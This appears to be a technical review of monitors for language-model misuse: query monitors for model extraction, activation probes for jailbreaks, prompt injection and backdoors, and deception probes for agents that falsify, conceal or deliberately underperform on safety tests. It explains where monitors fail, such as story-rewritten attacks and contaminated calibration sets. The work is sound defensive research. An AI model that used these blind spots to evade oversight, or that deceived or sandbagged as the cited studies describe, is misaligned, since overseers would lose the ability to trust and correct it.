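*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses real chatbot logs to test monitors that look for groups of accounts working together to copy a model. These monitors use text embeddings instead of activations. Thresholds set once on early weeks, with a target false alarm rate of 1%, raised alarms in 12% of later normal weeks. Calibrating on randomly resampled accounts also failed, because resampling broke up groups of ordinary users who ask about the same thing, such as students with the same homework.

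Khilar got better results by comparing each week with the four weeks before it and setting the threshold from whole past weeks. The best detector then had a false alarm rate of 0.7%, but the others ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%. The MMD test of Liu and colleagues had a false alarm rate of 11.6% on these logs, compared with 0.3% on their own datasets. Even the best detector responded to changes in topic rather than specifically to copying. It raised an alarm in about 80% of the weeks in which a few harmless accounts worked through a standard set of mathematics problems.

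A large number of test batches can make a false alarm rate look more certain than it is. One of Khilar's tests produced no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic, but these came from only 24 weeks. Samples from the same week share the same events, so the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

Updating the reference set keeps it current but can let attacks into it. When Liu and colleagues replaced 1% of their reference queries with attacks, detection of batches with 5% attacks fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they replaced 5%, the test flagged 62.7% of clean batches and only 0.3% of batches with 5% attacks, because the contaminated reference resembled the attacked traffic.

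Another way to reduce false alarms is to ignore changes that don't make requests look more abnormal. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) proposes giving every example an outlier score and testing whether the new batch contains more outliers than the reference set. This should make false alarms less likely when the mix of familiar topics changes slightly. It wouldn't help with the first Portuguese requests, which may have high outlier scores even though they are harmless.

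### Tracing the requests responsible

After an alarm, an operator can start with the requests that contributed most to it. SparKer scores each item separately, and one test used a set of ordinary photographs with pictures of striped textures mixed in. A threshold on the score selected 92.5% of the striped pictures and 1.1% of the others. If those rates held in a batch of 10,000 with 100 striped pictures, the operator would have to look through about 200 pictures, fewer than half of them striped textures. Some of the ordinary photographs selected also showed striped patterns, so the score responded to stripes, the feature that had changed, but stripes alone couldn't show which set a picture came from.

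Splitting the batch by account, application or language can make the cause of an alarm clearer. If attacks make up 1% of all traffic but 20% of the traffic from one application, about 100 requests from that application are enough to reach four standard errors, compared with 40,000 from all traffic. If an alarm disappears when the operator compares Portuguese requests with a Portuguese reference set, it probably came from a harmless change in language. But checking 100 groups at a false positive rate of 1% produces about one false alarm each time, so each group needs a stricter threshold.

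A detector may catch an attack but flag only a small part of it. When Khilar's best detector caught a campaign, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to that campaign. But it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so blocking just those would leave most of the campaign's accounts active.

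## Cost, labels and accuracy compared with trained probes

A trained linear probe reads the same activations as a summary statistic and does about as much arithmetic as the simplest statistics. Using a statistic mainly saves the operator from having to collect labelled attacks, and to collect more when attackers change their methods. Labels usually improve accuracy, but part of the improvement depends on new attacks resembling those in the training data.

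### Counting operations

As an example, a model has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, and receives a prompt of 1,024 tokens. A forward pass, the computation that produces the activations and the next-token prediction, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion operations per token and 16.4 trillion for the prompt.

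Computing the norm of a 4,096-dimensional activation vector means squaring each entry and adding the results, which takes about 8,200 operations per token. A linear probe takes about the same number, since it multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the products. The model itself performs about two million operations for each one that either monitor adds.

Estimating intrinsic dimension takes more computation because it requires the distance between every pair of tokens. The main step multiplies the 1,024 × 4,096 activation matrix by its transpose, which takes 2 × 1,024² × 4,096, or 8.6 billion, operations per layer. The number of pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length, so for a prompt ten times as long, this computation would rise from about 2% to roughly 15% of that used by the forward pass.

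The logit lens requires the most computation. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, applying the output matrix takes about a billion operations per token at each layer.

| Monitor | Operations for the prompt | Share of forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Norm, one layer, every token | 8.4 million | 0.00005% |
| Linear probe, one layer, every token | 8.4 million | 0.00005% |
| Linear probe, 32 layers, every token | 268 million | 0.002% |
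| Full Mahalanobis distance, 32 layers, last token | 1.1 billion | 0.007% |
| Neighbor distances, 32 layers | 275 billion | 1.7% |
| Logit-lens entropy, eight layers, every token | 8.6 trillion | 52% |

A monitor's operation count doesn't directly determine the delay it adds. Min and colleagues found that LCF, which compares the changes between layers with their normal values, kept throughput within 0.1% of the unmonitored model's. Sentinel, a probe discussed below, adds about 50 milliseconds per prompt, even though its network has fewer than 5 million parameters and needs only about 10 million operations. Most of that delay probably comes from collecting the activations and running extra software, which could slow down a summary statistic just as much.

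Both kinds of monitor need far less compute than a second language model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Saving compute is therefore a good reason to read activations, but not a reason to prefer a norm to a linear probe. The more elaborate statistics need more compute than the probe does.

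### How labels set the weights

Training starts with arbitrary weights, often zero, and changes them to reduce the probe's errors on labelled examples. Let *p* be the probability of harm that the probe assigns to an example, and let *y* be 1 if the example is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

For a probe that reads a single activation *x*, each training step adds a small multiple of (*y* − *p*)*x* to the weights.

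Suppose a harmful prompt has the activation (10, 1) and a harmless one has (10, −1). With all weights at zero, *p* is 0.5 for both. The harmful example adds half of (10, 1) to the weights and the harmless one subtracts half of (10, −1), so a step with a learning rate of 1 gives the weights (0, 1). The large first coordinate cancels because it is the same in both prompts, and the small second coordinate determines the score. The two activations have the same norm, so a norm alarm could not distinguish them.

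If a probe's weights start at zero and the training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the first training step always moves the weights in the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Some probes use this difference of means without further training. Further training adjusts the weights to separate the training examples as well as possible, but this can help less when the attacks differ from those in the training set.

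People don't have to label all of a probe's training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on synthetic conversations labelled by a larger classifier, and a quarter of the dataset was enough. Security experts curated and labelled the short attacks in Kramár and colleagues' data, along with the harmless requests that resemble them.

Once the labels exist, retraining can be quick. For a 72-billion-parameter model, Sentinel took about eight minutes to extract activations and 11 to train. Long prompts are harder to train on because their activations may not fit in the training hardware's memory. Kramár and colleagues found that including prompts of up to a million tokens made training 22 times as expensive.

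When the monitored model is updated, the operator has to train a new probe, because the old one was fitted to the old model's activations, but can often reuse the labelled prompts. A summary statistic also has to be recalibrated for each model, and sometimes for each application, but this requires only normal prompts. Using a summary statistic therefore saves the most work when attacks are rare, secret or quick to change.

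### From token scores to one score

A probe can score every token, so the operator needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a suspicious passage of ten consecutive tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. The mean is −0.94, so averaging over the whole prompt obscures the passage. The maximum is 5, but a harmless document with one token at 5 and the rest at −1 has the same maximum. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 5 for the prompt and −0.4 for the harmless document.

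An exponential moving average is another compromise. It updates a running score *e* with each new token score *s*:

*e*ⱼ = 0.5*s*ⱼ + 0.5*e*ⱼ₋₁

The monitor then uses the highest value of *e*, which would be about 2 for the stray token and nearly 5 for the ten-token passage.

Attention pooling learns a second set of weights, *q*, that controls how much each token counts:

score = Σⱼ exp(*q*·*x*ⱼ)(*w*·*x*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*x*ⱼ)

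The best pooling rule depends on the task. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found that attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best for recognizing high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. Their attention probe performed about as well as fine-tuned language models while using as little as a millionth of the computation.

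Mean pooling did much worse in tests by Kramár and colleagues, who trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long prompts in their tests surround a request with whole code repositories. The probe they selected for further experiments, called "rolling attention" below, passes each activation through a small neural network. It then computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

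| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
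| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

The two linear probes have the same kind of weights, but one misses almost every long attack and the other misses almost none. Pooling can therefore matter more than whether the activations contain the signal. The moving average's sensitivity also leads to false alarms on long documents, and it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

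### Probes in production

The rolling attention probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model judge. It flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues found that their two-threshold system, which sent about 8% of requests to Flash, had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

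Cunningham and colleagues monitor the answer as the model writes it, but each label applies to a whole conversation, and the opening of a harmful conversation may be innocent. A probe penalized during training for giving that opening a low score would learn to flag innocent text.

Their solution is to average the scores *z* over 16 consecutive tokens and weight the loss at each position by

weightₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ/τ)

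Here τ is a constant, which they set to 1, that controls how sharply the weights favor high scores. If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 2, the last one gets 99.5% of the weight. This weighting barely penalizes the probe for low scores on the innocent opening of a harmful conversation, but heavily penalizes a single false alarm in a harmless one.

Their probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The probe's scores were also less correlated with that classifier's scores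 than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. This helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

In production, the probe monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second-stage classifier. The final decision combines both scores, so the system's 0.05% refusal rate isn't the probe's false alarm rate. The whole system uses about a fortieth of the computation that a single classifier would need to read every conversation.

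No summary statistic in the studies discussed so far has comparable evidence from production traffic. LCF's false alarm rates of 12% to 22% come from small test sets, and an operator would need much lower rates before using LCF to refuse requests. The difference between LCF and Anthropic's probe is smaller when they are used as filters that pass cases to a second stage, because even the probe flags several percent of traffic in that role.

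### Sentinel and narrow training data

Sentinel shows how much a probe's results can depend on its training and test sets. To build it, Liu, He and colleagues first train a small probe on the last prompt token at each layer (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, 2026). They then keep five to eight layers that work well individually but respond differently to rewrites of harmful prompts. A small neural network takes the activations from those layers together as input.

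The training data consist of 1,000 descriptions of sexually explicit images and 1,000 short, cheerful sentences about home life. On Llama 3.1 8B, Sentinel detected 92% to 93% of harmful prompts in three collections aimed at image generators, with the false positive rate limited to 0.1%. Those collections contain only harmful prompts, so the harmless prompts used to measure false positives came from elsewhere. If they resembled the sentences about home life, avoiding false positives would have been easy.

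Results were much worse on a mixed collection of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text:

| False positive rate | Harmful texts detected, mixed collection |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 25.3% |
| 5% | 34.2% |

Sentinel's reported accuracy on this collection is 84.3%. The published precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would be about as accurate. The same figures imply that Sentinel flagged roughly 96% of the harmless texts at its default threshold.

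Sentinel flagged 91% of a separate set of jailbreaks even though its training data contained none, so some of what it learned does transfer. But it is unclear how useful this detection rate is without false alarm rates on ordinary chat requests. A statistic calibrated only on sentences about home life would probably have a similar problem, because almost any other request would look abnormal.

### Probes for deception

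Labels are harder to obtain for deception, because someone has to establish that a false statement was deceptive and not a mistake. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on situations outside the training data, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that logistic regression, the training method described above, best separated deceptive answers from unrelated conversations. The methods performed similarly at separating deceptive answers from honest ones.

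*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on AI agents that use tools under pressure. One probe targets falsification, and a combined detector also covers concealment and equivocation.

| Target | AUROC | Detection at 2% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 56.8% | 18.9% |
| All three behaviors | 0.943 | 35.9% | not given |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.979 can therefore miss four out of five cases at a strict threshold. The false positive rate is also per neutral turn, while the detection rate is per trajectory. If any turn could raise an alarm and turns were independent, a 2% false positive rate per turn would flag about a third of harmless 20-turn trajectories.

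The design also limits what the result shows about hidden knowledge. The agent was a Gemini model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed a replay of the agent's trajectory. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification that GLM could pick up from the record, and it could not read what Gemini internally represented as true. This is useful for auditing but provides little evidence about whether a probe can detect a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

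Nyoma's residual rank had an AUROC of 1.0 in the bluffing game without training on labelled lies, but the test used only a few dozen short factual questions. A useful comparison would be to run that statistic and a trained probe on the same agent trajectories, with prompts of matched length.

### LCF compared with a supervised detector

Min and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between a statistic that needs no labels (LCF) and a trained detector (LLMScan), testing both on the same jailbreak data. LCF was calibrated on 200 clean prompts, while LLMScan required training a separate small neural network for each combination of model and attack.

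| AUROC | Llama-3-8B: LCF / LLMScan | Qwen2.5-14B: LCF / LLMScan |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffixes (GCG) | 0.864 / 1.000 | 0.972 / 1.000 |
| DAN templates | 0.927 / 1.000 | 0.988 / 1.000 |
| Softer role-play | 0.896 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 1.000 |
| Plain harmful requests | 0.647 / 0.986 | 0.937 / 0.981 |
| Average gap | 0.16 | 0.03 |

On Llama-3, labels made the largest difference for plain harmful requests, which have no strange wording for LCF to detect. The average gap was 0.09 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.06 on Gemma-2-9B. Within the Qwen family, the gap was smaller for the larger model, but two models aren't enough to establish a general trend.

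The gap probably overstates the value of labels against new attacks. LLMScan was trained on 70% of the examples of each attack and tested on the other 30%, so it had already learned from the same kind of prompt. The DAN and role-play attacks had 50 prompts each, which left only about 15 of each for testing. Withholding an entire kind of jailbreak from training would have made the test more demanding.

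LLMScan is also a poor guide to how much compute probes need. It reruns the model, skipping one layer at a time and then replacing one token at a time, to measure how much each change affects the computation. That takes 65 to 113 forward passes per prompt, or 4.7 seconds for Qwen2.5-14B on an A100 GPU. A linear probe, like LCF, would use only the forward pass that the model already runs. A comparison between LCF and a linear probe trained on the same activations is missing.

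A smaller experiment by Min and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of labels. They trained several classifiers on LCF's layer scores from Llama-3, using labelled backdoor examples and withholding one kind of backdoor at a time for testing. The best classifier missed 5.6% of triggered prompts, compared with 9.4% for LCF across all 14 backdoors.

The paper does not report the classifier's false positive rate, so a looser threshold could explain part of the improvement. But labels could plausibly help by showing which layers to trust. In one classifier, the third-from-last layer accounted for 58% of the importance, compared with about 3% if all 32 layers counted equally. On one Llama-3 backdoor, that layer alone detected triggered prompts almost perfectly, while LCF missed 30% of them.

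### Which layerwise features matter

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) broke a probe into its components to see what its decisions depend on. They used nine models with 1.2 billion to 70 billion parameters and seven collections of safe and unsafe prompts. At each layer, they calculated three margins from the last prompt token's activation, using distances to the class averages, distances to the nearest labelled examples, and a trained linear boundary. Each margin is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side.

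The probe then computes features that summarize how each margin varies across layers. Some describe the margin's position, such as its final value or the share of layers where it is on the unsafe side. Others describe its movement toward the unsafe side between layers, or the shape of its whole path.

Suppose one prompt's margins are 1, −1, −2 and −3 across four layers, and another's are 6, 4, 3 and 2. Both move toward the unsafe side by 2, 1 and 1, so their change features are identical. But the first prompt is on the unsafe side at three of the four layers, while the second stays on the safe side at all four.

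Position mattered most. The table gives averages over the nine models. The last two columns show results on test prompts from one of the three hardest collections, which the researchers left out of training.

| Features used | AUROC, familiar collections | AUROC, hard unseen collections | Detection at 5% false positives, hard unseen collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |
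| Position only | 0.954 | 0.821 | 29.8% |
| Change between layers only | 0.900 | 0.781 | 27.2% |
| Shape only | 0.851 | 0.690 | 16.7% |
| Class averages only | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Trained linear boundary only | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |

The position group includes the net change from the first layer to the last, so it isn't fully separate from the other features. Still, adding those features barely changes the result. Reading many layers helps more than reading one. The best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.941 and detected 68.6% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false positive rate, while the full probe detected 75.0%.

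This seems to conflict with LCF, which scores changes between layers. But LCF subtracts whole activation vectors, whereas *Geometry-Lite* measures how a single margin moves, and that margin already depends on labels. A trained probe can also learn to ignore much of the ordinary variation that LCF removes by subtraction, so it may need that step less.

### Attacks missing from the training data

The last two rows of that table show a trade-off between two ways of using labels. A trained boundary is much better than class averages on familiar collections, but slightly worse on the hard unseen ones. Sim and Park also measured how far apart each method placed safe and unsafe prompts, relative to the spread within each group. On the hard unseen collections, the trained boundary kept 31% of the separation it had on the training data, while distances to the class averages kept about 95%. Much of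 the trained boundary's extra separation was evidently specific to the collections it was trained on.

When the test collection was left out of training, the best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.842 across the seven collections, and the full probe had 0.898. Both probes did better on collections they had been trained on. Similarly, Kramár and colleagues found that their rolling attention probe missed 2.4% of attacks modified with known jailbreak techniques, but 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories. Flash, a language model, missed 21% of the rewritten attacks, so they were difficult for it too.

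### Evidence before the last token

A probe can also miss a request like those in its training data because it reads the wrong token position. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on plain harmful and benign prompts, using only the last prompt token's activation, and tested them on harmful requests inside jailbreak templates.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo3 7B |
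|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests inside jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless sensitive prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but add to the already high false alarm rates. Increasing the probe's internal width from 64 to 1,024 raised jailbreak detection to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it to 55.7% on OLMo3.

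Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. The original request could be located in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and the probes detected all 279 at the tokens of the request. But taking the highest score over all positions also flagged every harmless prompt in the comparison set, which weakens the evidence that the signal was there. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores at other positions may mean little.

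A second method gives better evidence. Doda compressed each token's activation to 64 numbers and fitted two simple sequence models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to benign prompts. For a prompt of *T* tokens, the score is

*s* = (1/*T*) · [log *p*(tokens | harmful) − log *p*(tokens | benign)]

Here *p* is the probability density that each sequence model assigns to the compressed activations. The method caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes missed, and flagged only 6% to 15% of the harmless sensitive prompts. However, every prompt in a jailbreak template was harmful. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would show whether the score responds to the request or to the template. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

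Using every token doesn't always improve accuracy. In the Sentinel study, averaging activations over the prompt reduced accuracy on one collection to 33%, about 60 percentage points below the last-token version. Cunningham and colleagues' method avoids part of Doda's problem by training the probe on scores throughout the conversation and penalizing isolated high scores in harmless text.

Jailbreak templates may affect probes and LCF in opposite ways. Doda's probes detected fewer requests once a template surrounded them, whereas LCF flagged role-play and DAN prompts more often than plain harmful requests. Because the studies used different prompts and thresholds, their results can't show how many attacks both monitors would miss. The results suggest that a statistic that needs no labels could be more useful alongside a probe than in place of one, especially since running both adds almost no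 computation. Testing both on the same jailbreaks, with the combined false alarm rate held fixed, would show whether the statistic catches enough extra attacks to be worth adding.

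## False alarms at working thresholds

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks, and its monitor detects 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 15%. The monitor raises 95 true alarms and about 150,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,600 is real. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same detection rate, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about 9% of all alarms would be real.

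The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

If attacks become ten times rarer, *f* has to fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defense that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks, 8.3% when 0.1% are, and 0.9% when 0.01% are. These changes in how common attacks are don't affect AUROC.

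The assumed attack rate can therefore determine whether a monitor looks useful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that predict unethical behavior by a model, assumes a rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. A monitor that just meets both conditions has a false positive rate of 2.8%. If only one request in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

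Precision also depends on which harmless inputs the monitor receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that use records of an agent's tool calls instead of its activations. One with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12 false alarms for every true one when 2% of sessions were attacks. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At the same attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. Some summary statistics do even worse on hard negatives. For example, the entropy trend ranked harmless but sensitive prompts above harmful ones.

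### Detection at stricter thresholds

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more attacks. If the scores for attacks and benign requests follow normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor with 95% detection at a 15% false positive rate has an AUROC of 0.97. The table shows how the same monitor would perform at other thresholds, again with 100 attacks in a million requests.

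| False positive rate | Attacks detected | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 95 | 150,000 | 0.06% |
| 5% | 85 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 64 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 34 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 15 | 100 | 13% |

To detect 95 attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9996.

Probes with a small difference in AUROC can have a larger difference in detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. Sim and Park's multi-layer probe beat the best single-layer probe by only 0.014 in AUROC, but by 8 percentage points in detection rate at a 3% false positive rate.

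Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors at thresholds fixed in advance. One monitor, which combined activations with features of the text, had an AUROC of 0.957 for recognizing high-stakes requests. At a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate at or below 5%, it detected 64% of these requests. The actual false positive rate was only 0.7%, so the monitor would have detected more of them at a rate of exactly 5%.

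Another of Gao's monitors, tested on prompt injections against agents, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. At the threshold for a 5% false-alarm target, it detected none of the 38 cases in which an injection succeeded. Each case covered up to ten attempts at the same task, and the threshold had to allow for the highest score among the harmless attempts in a case. The AUROC for single attempts doesn't reflect this.

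Choosing the monitor with the highest AUROC can produce a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor to perform well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a target false positive rate of 10%, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. However, a version for a 5% target reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

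### Setting a threshold from clean examples

With 200 clean examples and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is roughly the 20th-highest score. Leave-one-out scoring, which refits the normal mean and spread without the example being scored, can change that example's score a lot. For example, among the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, the 14 is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean if both are calculated from all five values, but 9.7 if they are calculated from the other four.

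Leave-one-out scoring does not correct for having too few examples. Among 200 clean prompts, the expected number in the most extreme 0.1% is 0.2, so the sample probably contains none. The strictest threshold that the data support is the highest clean score. The chance that more than a share α of normal traffic exceeds the highest of *n* independent clean scores is (1 − α)^*n*. For α = 0.1% and *n* = 200, that chance is 82%. To reduce it to δ, the operator needs

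*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Gao uses this formula to check whether a calibration set is large enough. With δ = 5%, it gives these minimums:

| Target false positive rate | Clean examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

An operator who sets the threshold at the highest score among 200 normal prompts can be 95% confident only that the false alarm rate is below about 1.5%. Even with 2,995 prompts, the threshold depends on a single one, and a strange but harmless prompt could push it so high that the monitor misses most attacks. Fitting a curve to the scores and extrapolating requires fewer prompts but relies on an assumption about the rarest normal prompts, which are missing from the sample.

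The examples must also be independent, so 3,000 tokens from 30 conversations do not count as 3,000 examples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarm risk as the chance that any step of a safe output raises an alarm. For agents that may retry, Gao counts false alarms per task rather than per attempt. With a 5% false positive rate per attempt and independent errors, a monitor raises an alarm on about 40% of harmless tasks with ten attempts. Gao set no threshold in one test because it had only 23 independent clean tasks for calibration, too few even for a 10% target.

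### Why LCF exceeded its target

LCF's false positive rate exceeded its 10% target in all three sets of tests by Min and colleagues. It averaged 12.5% to 15.7% in the backdoor tests. In the jailbreak tests, it was 13% on Llama-3, 16.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, 17% on Gemma-2 and 22% on Qwen2.5-14B. In the prompt injection tests, it was between 13% and 19%.

The false alarm rate was above 10% for 53 of the 56 backdoored models, which suggests a bias as well as random error. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration sample. That sample does cause large random errors, since the threshold alone gives the true rate a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and measuring the rate on another 200 or so clean prompts adds a similar error. But random error should put the rate below 10% about as often as above it. The tests may share clean prompts, so they can't be treated as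 56 independent results.

LCF's leave-one-out step may contribute to false alarms because it refits only the covariance of the layer scores. The mean and standard deviation of each activation coordinate still come from all 200 examples, including the one being scored. For normally distributed coordinates, this makes a new clean prompt's squared layer score about 2% higher on average than a calibration prompt's. With 4,096 independent coordinates, that would shift the layer score by about 0.9 standard deviations. Real coordinates are correlated, so the shift is probably smaller relative to ordinary variation. Refitting every statistic for each example would show how much it matters.

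A stricter rule can allow for the random error. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 10%, an operator would use the 13th-highest of 200 clean scores as the threshold instead of roughly the 20th. The higher threshold would miss more attacks and would not fix a biased score.

Calibrating on prompts that differ from real traffic would not help. For example, LCF's calibration on general instructions failed to transfer to emails and coding questions. A company with an email assistant and a coding assistant would therefore need a calibration set for each.

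Gao found that a threshold based on 100 clean agent tasks, with a target false alarm rate of 10%, flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7%). Sample size can't explain the gap, because the chance of a result at least that high would have been under 0.2% if both sets had come from the same distribution.

### Which prompts produced a rate below 1.5%

*TrajGuard* reports a false positive rate below 1.5%. The benign prompts were 200 general instructions from Alpaca and 250 safe but sensitive-sounding questions from XSTest. The monitor produced no false positives on Alpaca, although 200 prompts are too few to rule out a rate of 1%. On XSTest, the false positive rate was 37% without any defense, presumably because the guarded model refused many of the questions. The monitor raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points.

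These figures include the language-model judge. Without it, the increase was 18.4 points, so the activation score may be no more precise than LCF's, though the two studies used different prompts. The threshold was the 99.5th percentile of benign scores, intended to keep false positives to at most 0.5%. The system still called the judge 6 times per 100 Alpaca prompts and 47 times per 100 XSTest prompts, probably because the percentile applies to scores at individual tokens, not to whole answers of up to 128 tokens.

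Waiting for three high scores in a row before acting reduces false alarms. Acting on a single high score would have raised the false positive rate by 8.9 percentage points on Vicuna 7B. Waiting for five would have raised it by only 0.8 points, but average attack success would have risen from 5% to 10%.

### When normal traffic changes

A threshold can fail after deployment because users change what they ask. For example, intrinsic dimension, effective rank and entropy can all change with prompt length. Suppose scores for ordinary prompts follow a standard normal distribution, and longer prompts then raise every score by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for 10% false positives would produce 22%, about twice as many, while one set for 0.1% would produce 0.48%, nearly five times as many. The same small shift therefore increases false positives by a larger factor when the threshold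 is stricter.

A low average false positive rate can also hide a high rate for one group. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless English requests and 40% of harmless Portuguese ones, and Portuguese grows to 5% of traffic, the overall false positive rate is only about 3%, but Portuguese speakers receive about two-thirds of the false alarms.

Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on four of five domains, such as banking and medicine, and tested them on the fifth. One detector's false positive rate was 12% to 32% on familiar domains and 50% to 72% on unseen ones. They then used 200 unlabelled records from the new domain to choose a threshold that restored the original alarm rate. This reduced the average false positive rate to between 22% and 31%, but another detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. Changing the threshold doesn't improve a score that no longer separates attacks from normal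 use.

Model updates can change activations even when requests stay the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) trained probes on two models and tested them, unchanged, after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, had little effect on AUROC, but fine-tuning often reduced it. Some probes were seven times as fragile as others.

An unchanged AUROC doesn't show that the old threshold still works. If an update doubled the length of every activation, the norm would rank requests exactly as before, but nearly all of their norms might exceed the threshold. Operators should check the false alarm rate on clean prompts after every update.

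### Recalibrating on recent traffic

Recent requests reflect current use, but they may include attacks. Suppose an operator recalibrates on 200 recent requests with a 10% false positive target, and the ten highest scores belong to attacks. Only ten of the 20 requests above the new threshold are normal, so the false positive rate falls to about 5% of the 190 normal requests. The monitor appears to have improved, but it now misses attacks that score between the old and new thresholds.

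Contamination is a bigger problem for strict thresholds. If the threshold is the highest of 3,000 scores, a single attack can raise it enough for an identical attack to pass. Even if only one request in 10,000 is an attack, there is a 26% chance that 3,000 requests include at least one.

Automatically discarding the highest scores would also remove unusual normal requests, which would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms. A person could instead review the 30 or so highest-scoring requests and remove only the attacks. That works for obvious jailbreaks, but a reviewer might not recognize a backdoor trigger that looks like an ordinary phrase.

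### Passing alarms to a second classifier

An alarm with a 15% false positive rate can still save money as a first filter. Suppose an expensive classifier reads only the requests that a cheaper statistic flags. Out of a million requests, the classifier would read about 150,000, which cuts its cost by about 85%. Anthropic's production probe passes on a smaller share of traffic, about 5.5%.

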